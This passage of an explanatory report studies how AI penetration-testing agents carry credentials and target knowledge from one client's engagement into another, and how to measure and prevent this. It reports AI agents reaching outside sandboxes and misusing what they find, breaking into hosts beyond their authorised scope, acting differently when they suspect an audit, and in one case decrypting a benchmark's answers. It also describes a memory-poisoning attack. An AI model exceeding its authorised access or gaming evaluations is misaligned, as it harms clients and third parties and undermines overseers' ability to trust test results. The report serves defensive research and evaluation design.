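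2. It looks for copied text, by dividing the length of the longest sequence of characters common to both texts (in the same order, though not necessarily adjacent) by the length of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more normally counts as a match.
3. It compares meanings, first for the whole text and then piece by piece, in case the agent has paraphrased one paragraph of a long document.
4. If nothing matches, it replaces the material with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

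The last step can detect influence that doesn't show in the wording, as when an old network map makes an agent try one server before another. But it depends on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done without the old memory. Evaluators can observe that behavior directly by running the agent with fresh memory as a control.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, earlier material was supposed to influence a later action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms in the other half, for a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. An older method, which mostly checks whether a path exists from source to action, found 108 of the 200 and raised 106 false alarms.

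NeuroTaint found all 60 flows identifiable from a marker or copied text, but only 75 of the 85 that required comparing meanings. This is encouraging for tracking credentials, since a password has to be exact to work, but less so for target knowledge, which an agent can reword.

The benchmark labels each scenario by what it was designed to produce, which may differ from what an agent does in it. The main results used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, recall fell to 0.547, at least partly because the stronger model refused to comply with some of the attacks, which left nothing to trace in those cases.

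### Willingness to use access outside a sandbox

Anthropic has measured something closer to the final step of carryover, when an agent has access it should not use and decides whether to use it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach, and puts something that would help with the task outside the sandbox.

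Recent Claude models reached outside their sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, but O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that they then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test used 26 environments and that the newer models misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6 percent of scenarios. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests.

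The rates for reaching outside and for misuse differ so much because they measure different acts. A model can look outside a sandbox without using anything there, and it can use a file in a way Anthropic doesn't consider misuse. The same models may appear to misbehave in about 30 percent of scenarios or about 1 percent, depending on which act a tester counts.

All of these figures measure how willing an agent is to use access it finds during the task. They do not measure memory, because the access comes from the current environment rather than an earlier job. A model that leaves such access alone might still use an old password from its own notes, especially if the notes don't say whose it is. A model that readily reaches outside a sandbox may carry over no passwords because its memory system never stores them.

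### A test with two engagements

Some studies cover two sessions. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tested attacks on the memory of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent encountered planted content in one session, and the researchers checked whether it saved the content and whether this affected an unrelated task later. They ran 15 trials for each of eight combinations of four scenarios and two settings. The agent always saved the content in six combinations, and the attack eventually worked in 53 to 100 percent of trials across all eight. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary carryover, because the planted content was written to change the agent's behavior, while a stored password contains no instruction to use it.

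Agents can store credentials even when no attacker is involved. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a legitimate request to read a project's configuration file and save the key findings for later. The agent complies and saves the file's passwords in its notes.

A direct test could combine these elements as follows, with both clients simulated on an isolated network:

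1. In the first engagement, the agent tests client A. The researchers have planted a password where a competent agent will find it. They generate a new random one for each run, so that it is unique and nobody could guess it.
2. The first engagement ends, and the agent receives notice that its authorization is over. Its memory system saves whatever it normally saves, without any special instruction.
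3. In the second engagement, the agent tests client B under a written scope. A decoy server outside that scope accepts A's password and appears to offer a shortcut to the agent's goal.
4. As a fresh-memory control, the same agent does the second job with everything from the first one removed.

The researchers would record whether the agent stored the password, whether the password later reappeared in its context and whether the agent tried it on the decoy. An attempt should count even if the login fails. They could also hide a copy of the password somewhere obscure in B's network, since in practice a supplier's password may be present in several customers' networks. The control would then show how often an agent finds that copy without using memory.

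Carryover is less obvious when an agent uses A's password on servers that B does want attacked. An out-of-scope decoy would miss this, so the test also needs a decoy inside the scope. In some runs, the terms set by A and B should both permit the reuse, because otherwise an agent that ignores its memory would get a perfect score. EAL-Bench's paired requests and the completeness score in *CIMemories* guard against the same problem.

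Another version of the test would keep the agent's memory of A but delete the password from it. An agent that has already done one job may be more skilled, and so more likely to find the hidden copy or the decoy. Comparing the results of this version with those of the full-memory version would separate the effect of the password from the effect of experience.

### The arithmetic, with invented numbers

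Suppose that researchers run the test 200 times with memory and 200 times without it.

| Result | Runs | Share of the previous step | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stores the password | 120 | 60% | 60% |
| Agent retrieves it in the second job | 60 | 50% | 30% |
| Agent tries it on the decoy | 18 | 30% | 9% |
| Control: agent finds the copy and tries it | 1 | – | 0.5% |

The rate with memory is the product of the three steps:

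0.60 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.09

Subtracting the control's 0.5 percent leaves 8.5 percentage points as the effect of memory. With 200 runs on each side, the 95 percent margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 4 to 13 points. This estimate is precise enough to show that memory has an effect, but not to rank two agents that differ by a few points.

A report could also mistakenly quote the 30 percent from the third row as the carryover rate. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) warns against the same mistake in studies of planted instructions. The rate at which stored instructions take effect is not the rate for the whole attack, which also has to get them stored. Both numbers are useful, since the 9 percent shows how often the whole sequence happens and the 30 percent shows how the agent behaves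 once it can see the password.

Measuring the steps separately also helps predict the effect of an upgrade. If a new search function raised retrieval from 50 to 90 percent, the overall rate would rise to 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.30, or 16.2 percent, even though the model was no more likely to misuse a password it had retrieved.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may notice that a password that happens to open a convenient server looks like a trap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's audits of its own models. In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, investigators found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no indication of how much this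 awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

A model that suspects a test might show either less carryover or more. It might leave the decoy alone to make a good impression, or attack it because it assumes that nothing in a simulation can be harmed. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports a more extreme reaction, in which the model in some cases recognized a benchmark for finding obscure information on the web and decrypted its answers.

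The control removes only part of this problem. If the agent is equally suspicious with and without its memory, the comparison is still fair at that level of suspicion. But remembering a password and then finding a server that accepts it may itself make the agent suspicious, which can hardly happen without the memory. Researchers could look for signs of suspicion in the transcripts and report results separately for runs with and without such signs. They could also plant several passwords in the first job, most of which open nothing in the second, so that a match looks less contrived.

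### Rare events

Seeing no carryover in 200 runs of the test does not show that an agent is safe. By a common rule of thumb, zero events in *n* runs are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, or 1.5 percent for 200 runs. The invented firm described earlier, whose agents carry out 5,000 tests a year, could then have as many as 75 cases a year if each test offered the same opportunity for carryover. Lowering the upper limit to one case in 5,000 would take about 15,000 runs without carryover.

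Searching the logs of real work covers far more runs, but it can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, which found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, and the search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

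Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the wider search included many transcripts in which a break-in was hardly possible. For the same reason, an operator should divide cases of carryover by the number of engagements in which an old credential could have worked, a number it may not know. Searching logs for carryover also requires a list of old credentials, which an operator will no longer have if it has properly deleted its clients' passwords. It could instead keep a one-way fingerprint of each password, which would allow a match without storing the password in readable form.

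### Knowledge in the weights and other hidden copies

The fresh-memory control works only if deleting the memory removes what the agent learned from A. Deletion doesn't do this if the developer has also trained the model on transcripts of A's engagement. The agent would then have the password with or without its memory store, and the difference between the two groups of runs would be close to zero despite frequent carryover.

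Newly generated passwords cannot already be in the model's weights, so using them avoids confusing recall from the weights with recall from the memory store. It also means the test measures only the memory store. To test the weights, researchers would have to plant a password in a simulated engagement, train the model on the transcripts, and compare it with a copy that had the same training without that engagement. Both copies would start the second engagement with an empty memory store.

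General knowledge can make an action look like carryover when it isn't. Most of NeuroTaint's false alarms on TaintBench came from actions that only resembled the earlier material or that the model could have produced from what it already knew. Similarly, an agent might try a common factory password at B that it had also seen at A. The control would show whether the agent needed its memory to do so.

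Researchers also have to clear every other place where the password might survive, including log files, saved tokens and services that several runs share. If OpenAI had run such a control in July and emptied only the agents' own contexts, the agents could still have read one another's credentials on the package server. A control that leaves the hidden copy out of B's network can reveal such a leak. A random password should never turn up in that control, so even one attempt to use it means the password reached the agent by a route the researchers missed.

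## How carryover can be prevented

A remembered password causes harm in a later engagement only if it still works and the agent can retrieve and use it. The client can disable the password, and the operator can keep it away from the model, restrict who can retrieve it, or delete it. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from personal assistants and coding agents, not attack agents.

### Changing credentials after the test

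When a test ends, the client can change every password and key that the testers obtained, revoke live tokens and close any accounts it opened for the test. This works whatever the agent remembers, and the client can do it without the operator's cooperation.

The client needs to know which credentials to change. Testers at EU banks already have to report the accounts they compromised, but an agent may have collected passwords that it never reported. If the agent obtained a signing key, the client has to replace the key as well as the tokens, as OpenAI's experience on July 19 shows.

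Credentials that a client issues for a test are the easiest to manage. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* recommends that customers keep test credentials in a secure store, change them after each round of testing and check the access logs for unauthorized use. Passwords that the agent discovers are harder to manage, because other people and programs depend on them. For example, changing a backup program's password can stop the backups until someone updates it on every machine that uses it.

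Changing passwords doesn't remove an agent's knowledge of the target, and an agent that remembers an unrepaired weakness may not need a password. A client also can't change credentials that belong to its suppliers.

### Keeping secrets away from the model

A vault is a secure store for secrets, run by software outside the model. The model receives only a reference, such as "ACCESS_TOKEN_03". To log in, the model requests a connection using that reference, and the software checks the request and inserts the real secret. The agent's notes and summaries contain the reference instead of the secret. In *Turn* (2026), a programming language for agents, the reference holds only the name of the service that issued the credential.

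Ridge Security's *Your Pentest Agent Needs the Credential. Its LLM Doesn't* (2026) describes how the company's penetration-testing product does this with passwords and tokens that an agent discovers. The software has to recognize a secret in a tool's output before it reaches the model. That is difficult because secrets also appear in screenshots and error messages, and a filter that removes everything suspicious makes the agent less useful. The company warns that secrets can still end up in logs, caches and saved files. It gives no test results for its product and says that existing benchmarks do not cover the whole sequence from discovery to authorized use.

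In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault belonging to their own company, Corvic. All 16 checks had the expected result. A program logged in to GitHub without containing the credential, and the vault did not send the credential to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. Separately, one connection failed because the vault put the credential in the wrong part of the request. Kenney and colleagues call their sample small, and it covered only credentials that someone had stored in advance.

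Corvic's vault sends each credential only to the service it belongs to. A testing agent needs more freedom, since trying a discovered password on other machines is a normal part of a test. An operator could instead tie each credential to the scope of the engagement that produced it. The vault would then block the agent from sending client A's passwords to client B's servers, even if both clients were being tested at the same time.

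A vault doesn't reduce the access a credential grants. Kenney and colleagues rated the risk from over-broad permissions at 20 out of 25 without a vault and 15 with one, based on judgment rather than measurement. A vault also leaves network maps and lists of weaknesses in the agent's memory.

### Ending access when the task ends

An agent that never saw the password still has access after the job if its reference to the password still works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 89 sources, discusses tokens that remain valid after a task is complete. It covers two responses, which are checkpoints where an agent must get permission again and revocation triggered by an event. Revocation matters when a client stops a test before its end date. If checkpoints produce too many approval requests, people may stop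 reading them.

*Lingering Authority* tested revocation on coding agents. Its software, PORTICO, gives an agent a temporary reference to a file and cancels that reference after a trusted event, such as a passed test or a person's decision. The agent cannot extend its access by writing that it still needs the file. A comparison system gave the same access at the same times but never cancelled it. Both systems completed all 10 tasks. When the agent later tried to reuse the access, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts and the comparison system allowed all 10.

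These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they do not measure how often agents would try to reuse old access on their own. Revocation also lowered the completion rate. In supplementary runs on real software projects, agents finished 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 without revocation. The unfinished runs were partly due to access sometimes ending too early and the agent not asking for it again.

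PORTICO cancels access without erasing anything from the model's context, so the agent may still remember the file's name. Revocation works for a client's password only if the model never saw it, which is a good reason to combine revocation with a vault.

Timing is another difficulty, because an agent might be given permission a minute before a test ends and use it to log in a minute after. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes checking permission again when an action takes effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds a way to account for all the work that results from one permission, including tasks the agent handed to other agents. Otherwise, an operator could stop the main agent while a helper it had started kept working.

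### Dividing memory by client

An operator can give each client a separate memory store, or keep one store and check permission before retrieving anything from it. The check has to happen before the text reaches the model, because by the time a later filter removes a password from the agent's report, the password may already have influenced what the agent did.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a simple rule for personal assistants that talk to several people. Each stored fact carries its audience, meaning the people present when the assistant learned it. The assistant may retrieve fact *F* in conversation *C* only if

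*V*(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*F*)

where *V*(*C*) is the set of people in the current conversation and Aud(*F*) is the fact's audience. In other words, everyone present now must also have been present then. If the software can't tell who is present, it retrieves only public facts.

In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the model's context, and all 16 scenarios that called for the public-only fallback triggered it. Liu points out that the zero follows from the rule, so it doesn't measure resistance to attack. The rule sometimes withholds facts that everyone present already knows, if they learned them separately. It also withholds certain summaries from everyone but the assistant's owner, because these summaries mix facts from several audiences and the software can't check each fact.

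In penetration testing, the audience of a password found at client A would be the operator and A. The agent can't retrieve the password while testing client B, because B is present and was not part of that audience. However, the owner of an assistant belongs to every audience and can retrieve everything when alone with it. If the operator takes the owner's place, the operator has to count B as present throughout B's test, even when nobody at B can see the agent's work. Otherwise the agent could use all of A's data to plan its attack on B.

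Real memory systems have failed to keep such divisions. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a system that was supposed to separate groups of agents. When agents searched for a record belonging to another group, about 44 percent of searches returned it. An agent could also fetch another group's record by its identifier until the developers fixed this on May 31, 2026.

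A memory can be shared by mistake if its owner label is missing. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug in which a user named Alice told her agent about a meeting, and the step that extracted facts from the conversation didn't copy the agent's name onto the new entry. The system treated entries with no owner as shared by everyone. The developers fixed the bug with one line of code before it affected any outside user. The system in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) has a safer default, which is to treat a memory as private if its sharing label is missing or malformed.

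Successive checks reduce the risk from a single mistake. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment with synthetic users in which any one of three measures stopped one user's entries from reaching another: splitting the store, filtering by owner, or rechecking ownership after retrieval. None of these would have stopped the carryover at OpenAI, because the agents used a package server that nobody had treated as memory.

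Strict division of the agent's memory also prevents it from applying lessons from one client's test to the next, unless the operator provides a separate way to carry over general techniques.

### Labels with a purpose and an expiry date

Dividing memory by client doesn't prevent carryover when the same client returns with a smaller scope. A provenance label can also record the engagement an item came from, the systems it concerns, what the agent may use it for and when that permission ends.

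*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) turns such labels into conditions for retrieval. An agent may read item *d* for user *u* only if

κ(*d*) ≤ *C*, and *u* ∈ ACL(*d*), and scope(*d*) ∩ Θ ≠ ∅, and purpose ∈ *P*

Here κ(*d*) is the item's sensitivity and *C* is the highest level the agent may read. ACL(*d*) lists the permitted users, Θ is the agent's current scope and *P* is the set of allowed purposes. New memories also carry a time limit. A map from the retailer's March test would fail the user and scope conditions during the hospital's test in May, because the hospital is not a permitted user and the map covers none of its systems. If the retailer returned in May, the map would pass both, and only its purpose or time limit could exclude it.

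If the agent summarizes two notes together, the safest label for the summary allows only the uses that both notes allow and has the earlier expiry date. A summary of notes from clients A and B could then not be used in tests of either client, which gives the operator a reason never to mix them.

Bhattarai and Vu argue that ordinary software has to enforce labels, because a model reads labels as text and other text can imitate them. In *HEAMS*, a set of benchmarks for memory systems, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) instead tested having a language model judge each retrieved item. Private details leaked in 57.6 percent of tasks without this check and 31.8 percent with it, while the share of helpful answers fell from 74.9 to 70.1 percent. Exact labels should do better than this check if they are correct.

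Whether labels are correct depends on who writes them. In *MemLineage* (2026), the people and programs that add entries sign them with cryptographic keys so others can verify who wrote them, but a signature doesn't make an entry true. The models in EAL-Bench misread permissions even when they cited the right messages. The software that runs the engagement should therefore fill in the client, scope and end date from the signed rules of engagement, and leave the model to write only the note.

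### Letting only general technique through

An operator that separates its memory between engagements can still keep a shared collection of general techniques. Agents propose lessons, and a reviewer approves only those that don't identify a client or system. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) includes controls for this process, with separate rules for who may create, approve, edit, delete and share each memory.

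A language model could do the reviewing, but Goel and colleagues found that one made many mistakes in a similar job. It screened 96 one-sentence facts under 12 policies, each prohibiting one category of information. Without screening, the memory system could recall every fact. With screening, it still recalled up to 15.6 percent of the prohibited facts and lost about the same share of the permitted ones. Those facts were simple and fell into clear categories. A lesson that describes the operator's only hospital client without naming it would probably be harder to catch.

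A human reviewer who knows the client list could recognize that hospital, at a price. If the invented firm described earlier ran 5,000 tests a year, and each produced two proposed lessons that took five minutes to review, the work would take

5,000 × 2 × 5 / 60 ≈ 833 hours

a year, or roughly half of one person's working time.

The operator can also test its review by planting facts. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) hides private information in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-finished loan application, and checks whether it reaches the program that writes memories, the user's own store or another user's store. The operator could plant an invented server name in a practice engagement and search the shared collection for it afterwards.

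Some systems also require approval on the receiving side. Lin and colleagues describe Zep Agent Skills, which links each learned procedure to the records that support it. Passing a procedure to another part of the system requires approval there, because a procedure that worked in one place isn't necessarily permitted elsewhere. If the operator deletes a supporting record, the system removes the procedure from search until someone repairs it.

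### Deleting what the agent stored

Telling an agent to forget something usually fails. Goel and colleagues made 100 such requests to each of five memory systems. The best system carried out 47 and the next best 19, while the other three carried out none. These failures were partly due to how the researchers connected the systems. For example, one of the three can delete records by number, but the benchmark did not give its agents that function. Even the best system only hid entries from search and kept the originals in a log. Operators should therefore delete records directly in the database instead of asking the agent to forget them.

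Deleting the original record is not enough to prevent carryover, because copies can survive elsewhere. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets in long conversations and had a language model write memories from the conversations. After deleting the messages that contained the secrets, they searched every remaining file and recovered 70 of the 71. The model had copied many of the secrets into summaries, and others survived in unused parts of the database or in the search index. Mem0, a popular memory system, also writes the text of deleted memories into its history file.

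Encrypting each item separately and destroying the key for the deleted message helped very little, because the summaries had keys of their own. The researchers still recovered 67 secrets. Their own system, Linera, links the keys. If the model writes a summary after seeing items 1 to *m*, then the summary's key is

*k* = *H*(*k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₘ, *s*)

where *k*₁ to *k*ₘ are the keys of those items, *s* is a secret value specific to the summary, and *H* is a function that nobody can compute without all of its inputs. Once the operator destroys *k*₁, nobody can work out the summary's key again, or the key of anything written from that summary. This also makes copies in old backups unreadable, as long as nobody kept a backup of the keys. With Linera, the researchers recovered none of the 71 secrets.

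The disadvantage is that Linera also erases memories that contain nothing secret, if the model had the deleted item in its context when it wrote them. When a random share *p* of messages goes, a memory based on *f* messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*

If an agent forgets 1 percent of its messages, a memory based on 100 messages has a 37 percent chance of surviving. In the experiment, forgetting 1 percent of messages erased 73.0 percent of the memories when the model summarized whole sessions, and 3.8 percent when it took notes on four messages at a time. Rewriting the lost summaries from the surviving messages restored the quality of the agent's answers but took more computation.

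An operator can delete all of client A's data without losing any of client B's if the agent never had both clients' data in its context when it wrote a memory. Shared techniques are harder to handle. Linera would also erase a reviewed lesson that came from A's test, unless the reviewer wrote it out as a new item and took responsibility for keeping information about A out of it.

According to Ameur and colleagues, no such scheme can erase information in the model's weights, copies that left the system before the request, or facts that other sources repeat. If a developer has trained a model on transcripts of A's test, deleting the transcripts leaves the weights unchanged.

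A client that wants proof of deletion could ask the operator to probe for the deleted items. Lin and colleagues define "verified forgetting" as keeping the chance that such a probe exposes deleted content below a preset limit. The operator should run the same probes before deletion, to show that they can find the items, and again after restoring any backup.

### The measures applied to clients A and B

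In the earlier example, an agent that remembered A's test got into 42 hosts outside B's scope, 30 belonging to A and 12 to the supplier. It also used the password of the supplier's technicians to enter six extra hosts at B. The table shows how many of these hosts the agent could still enter after each measure, assuming that the agent depends on passwords and that A's own passwords open all 30 of A's hosts.

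| Measure taken alone | Out-of-scope hosts still open (of 42) | Extra hosts at B still open (of 6) | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changes every credential on its network | 12 | 6 | A knows what to change |
| The supplier changes its technicians' password | 30 | 0 | Someone tells the supplier |
| References expire with A's test | 0 | 0 | The vault recognized every password |
| Memory divided by client | 0 | 0 | No copy in logs, shared services or weights |
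| Labels limit each item to A's test | 0 | 0 | Labels are correct and software enforces them |
| Only general technique passes | 0 | 0 | The reviewer notices A's and the supplier's details |
| The operator deletes A's data | 0 | 0 | No summary, index, log or backup survives |

The zeros are correct only if each measure works perfectly, and the evidence gives little reason to expect that. Using several measures helps most if they fail for different reasons. A missing owner label could cause both the division of memory and the expiry date to fail, but it would not affect a password that A had already changed. Dividing the memory, in turn, protects the supplier's 12 hosts even if nobody has told the supplier about the problem.

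### Keeping findings for repeat tests

Clients have good reasons to let an agent remember some things. A retest checks whether the client has fixed the weaknesses found last time, so it requires a list of them. Memory also improves agents' work more generally. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, memory raised the completeness of their work by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points. It also raised the rate at which information became visible to the wrong users, from 14.9–28.0 percent to 35.6–50.0 percent.

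A client can get much of the benefit by authorizing specific uses. A's rules of engagement might say:

- The operator may keep the list of findings and the network map for 12 months, in a store that it uses only for A.
- The agent may use them only to retest systems that A names in a new signed scope.
- The operator may not keep passwords, keys or tokens. A will issue new ones for the retest.
- The operator will delete everything on the expiry date, or earlier if A asks.

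Software can turn these terms into labels that give the owner, purpose and expiry date. The new signed scope would then act like a trusted event in PORTICO and reopen access to the stored findings, which the agent's own notes could not do. The terms cannot cover the supplier's password, because A has no right to approve its use elsewhere.

A could also ask for the retest in two stages. The agent would start with an empty memory, to show what someone new to the target could do. It would receive the old findings only after the operator had recorded those results.

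Client A could store the findings itself. At the end of the test, the operator would give A the findings in an encrypted, signed file and delete its own copy. A would return the file when it ordered the next test. A would have to protect a sensitive file, but it would no longer depend on the operator to keep its data separate from other clients' data for a year.
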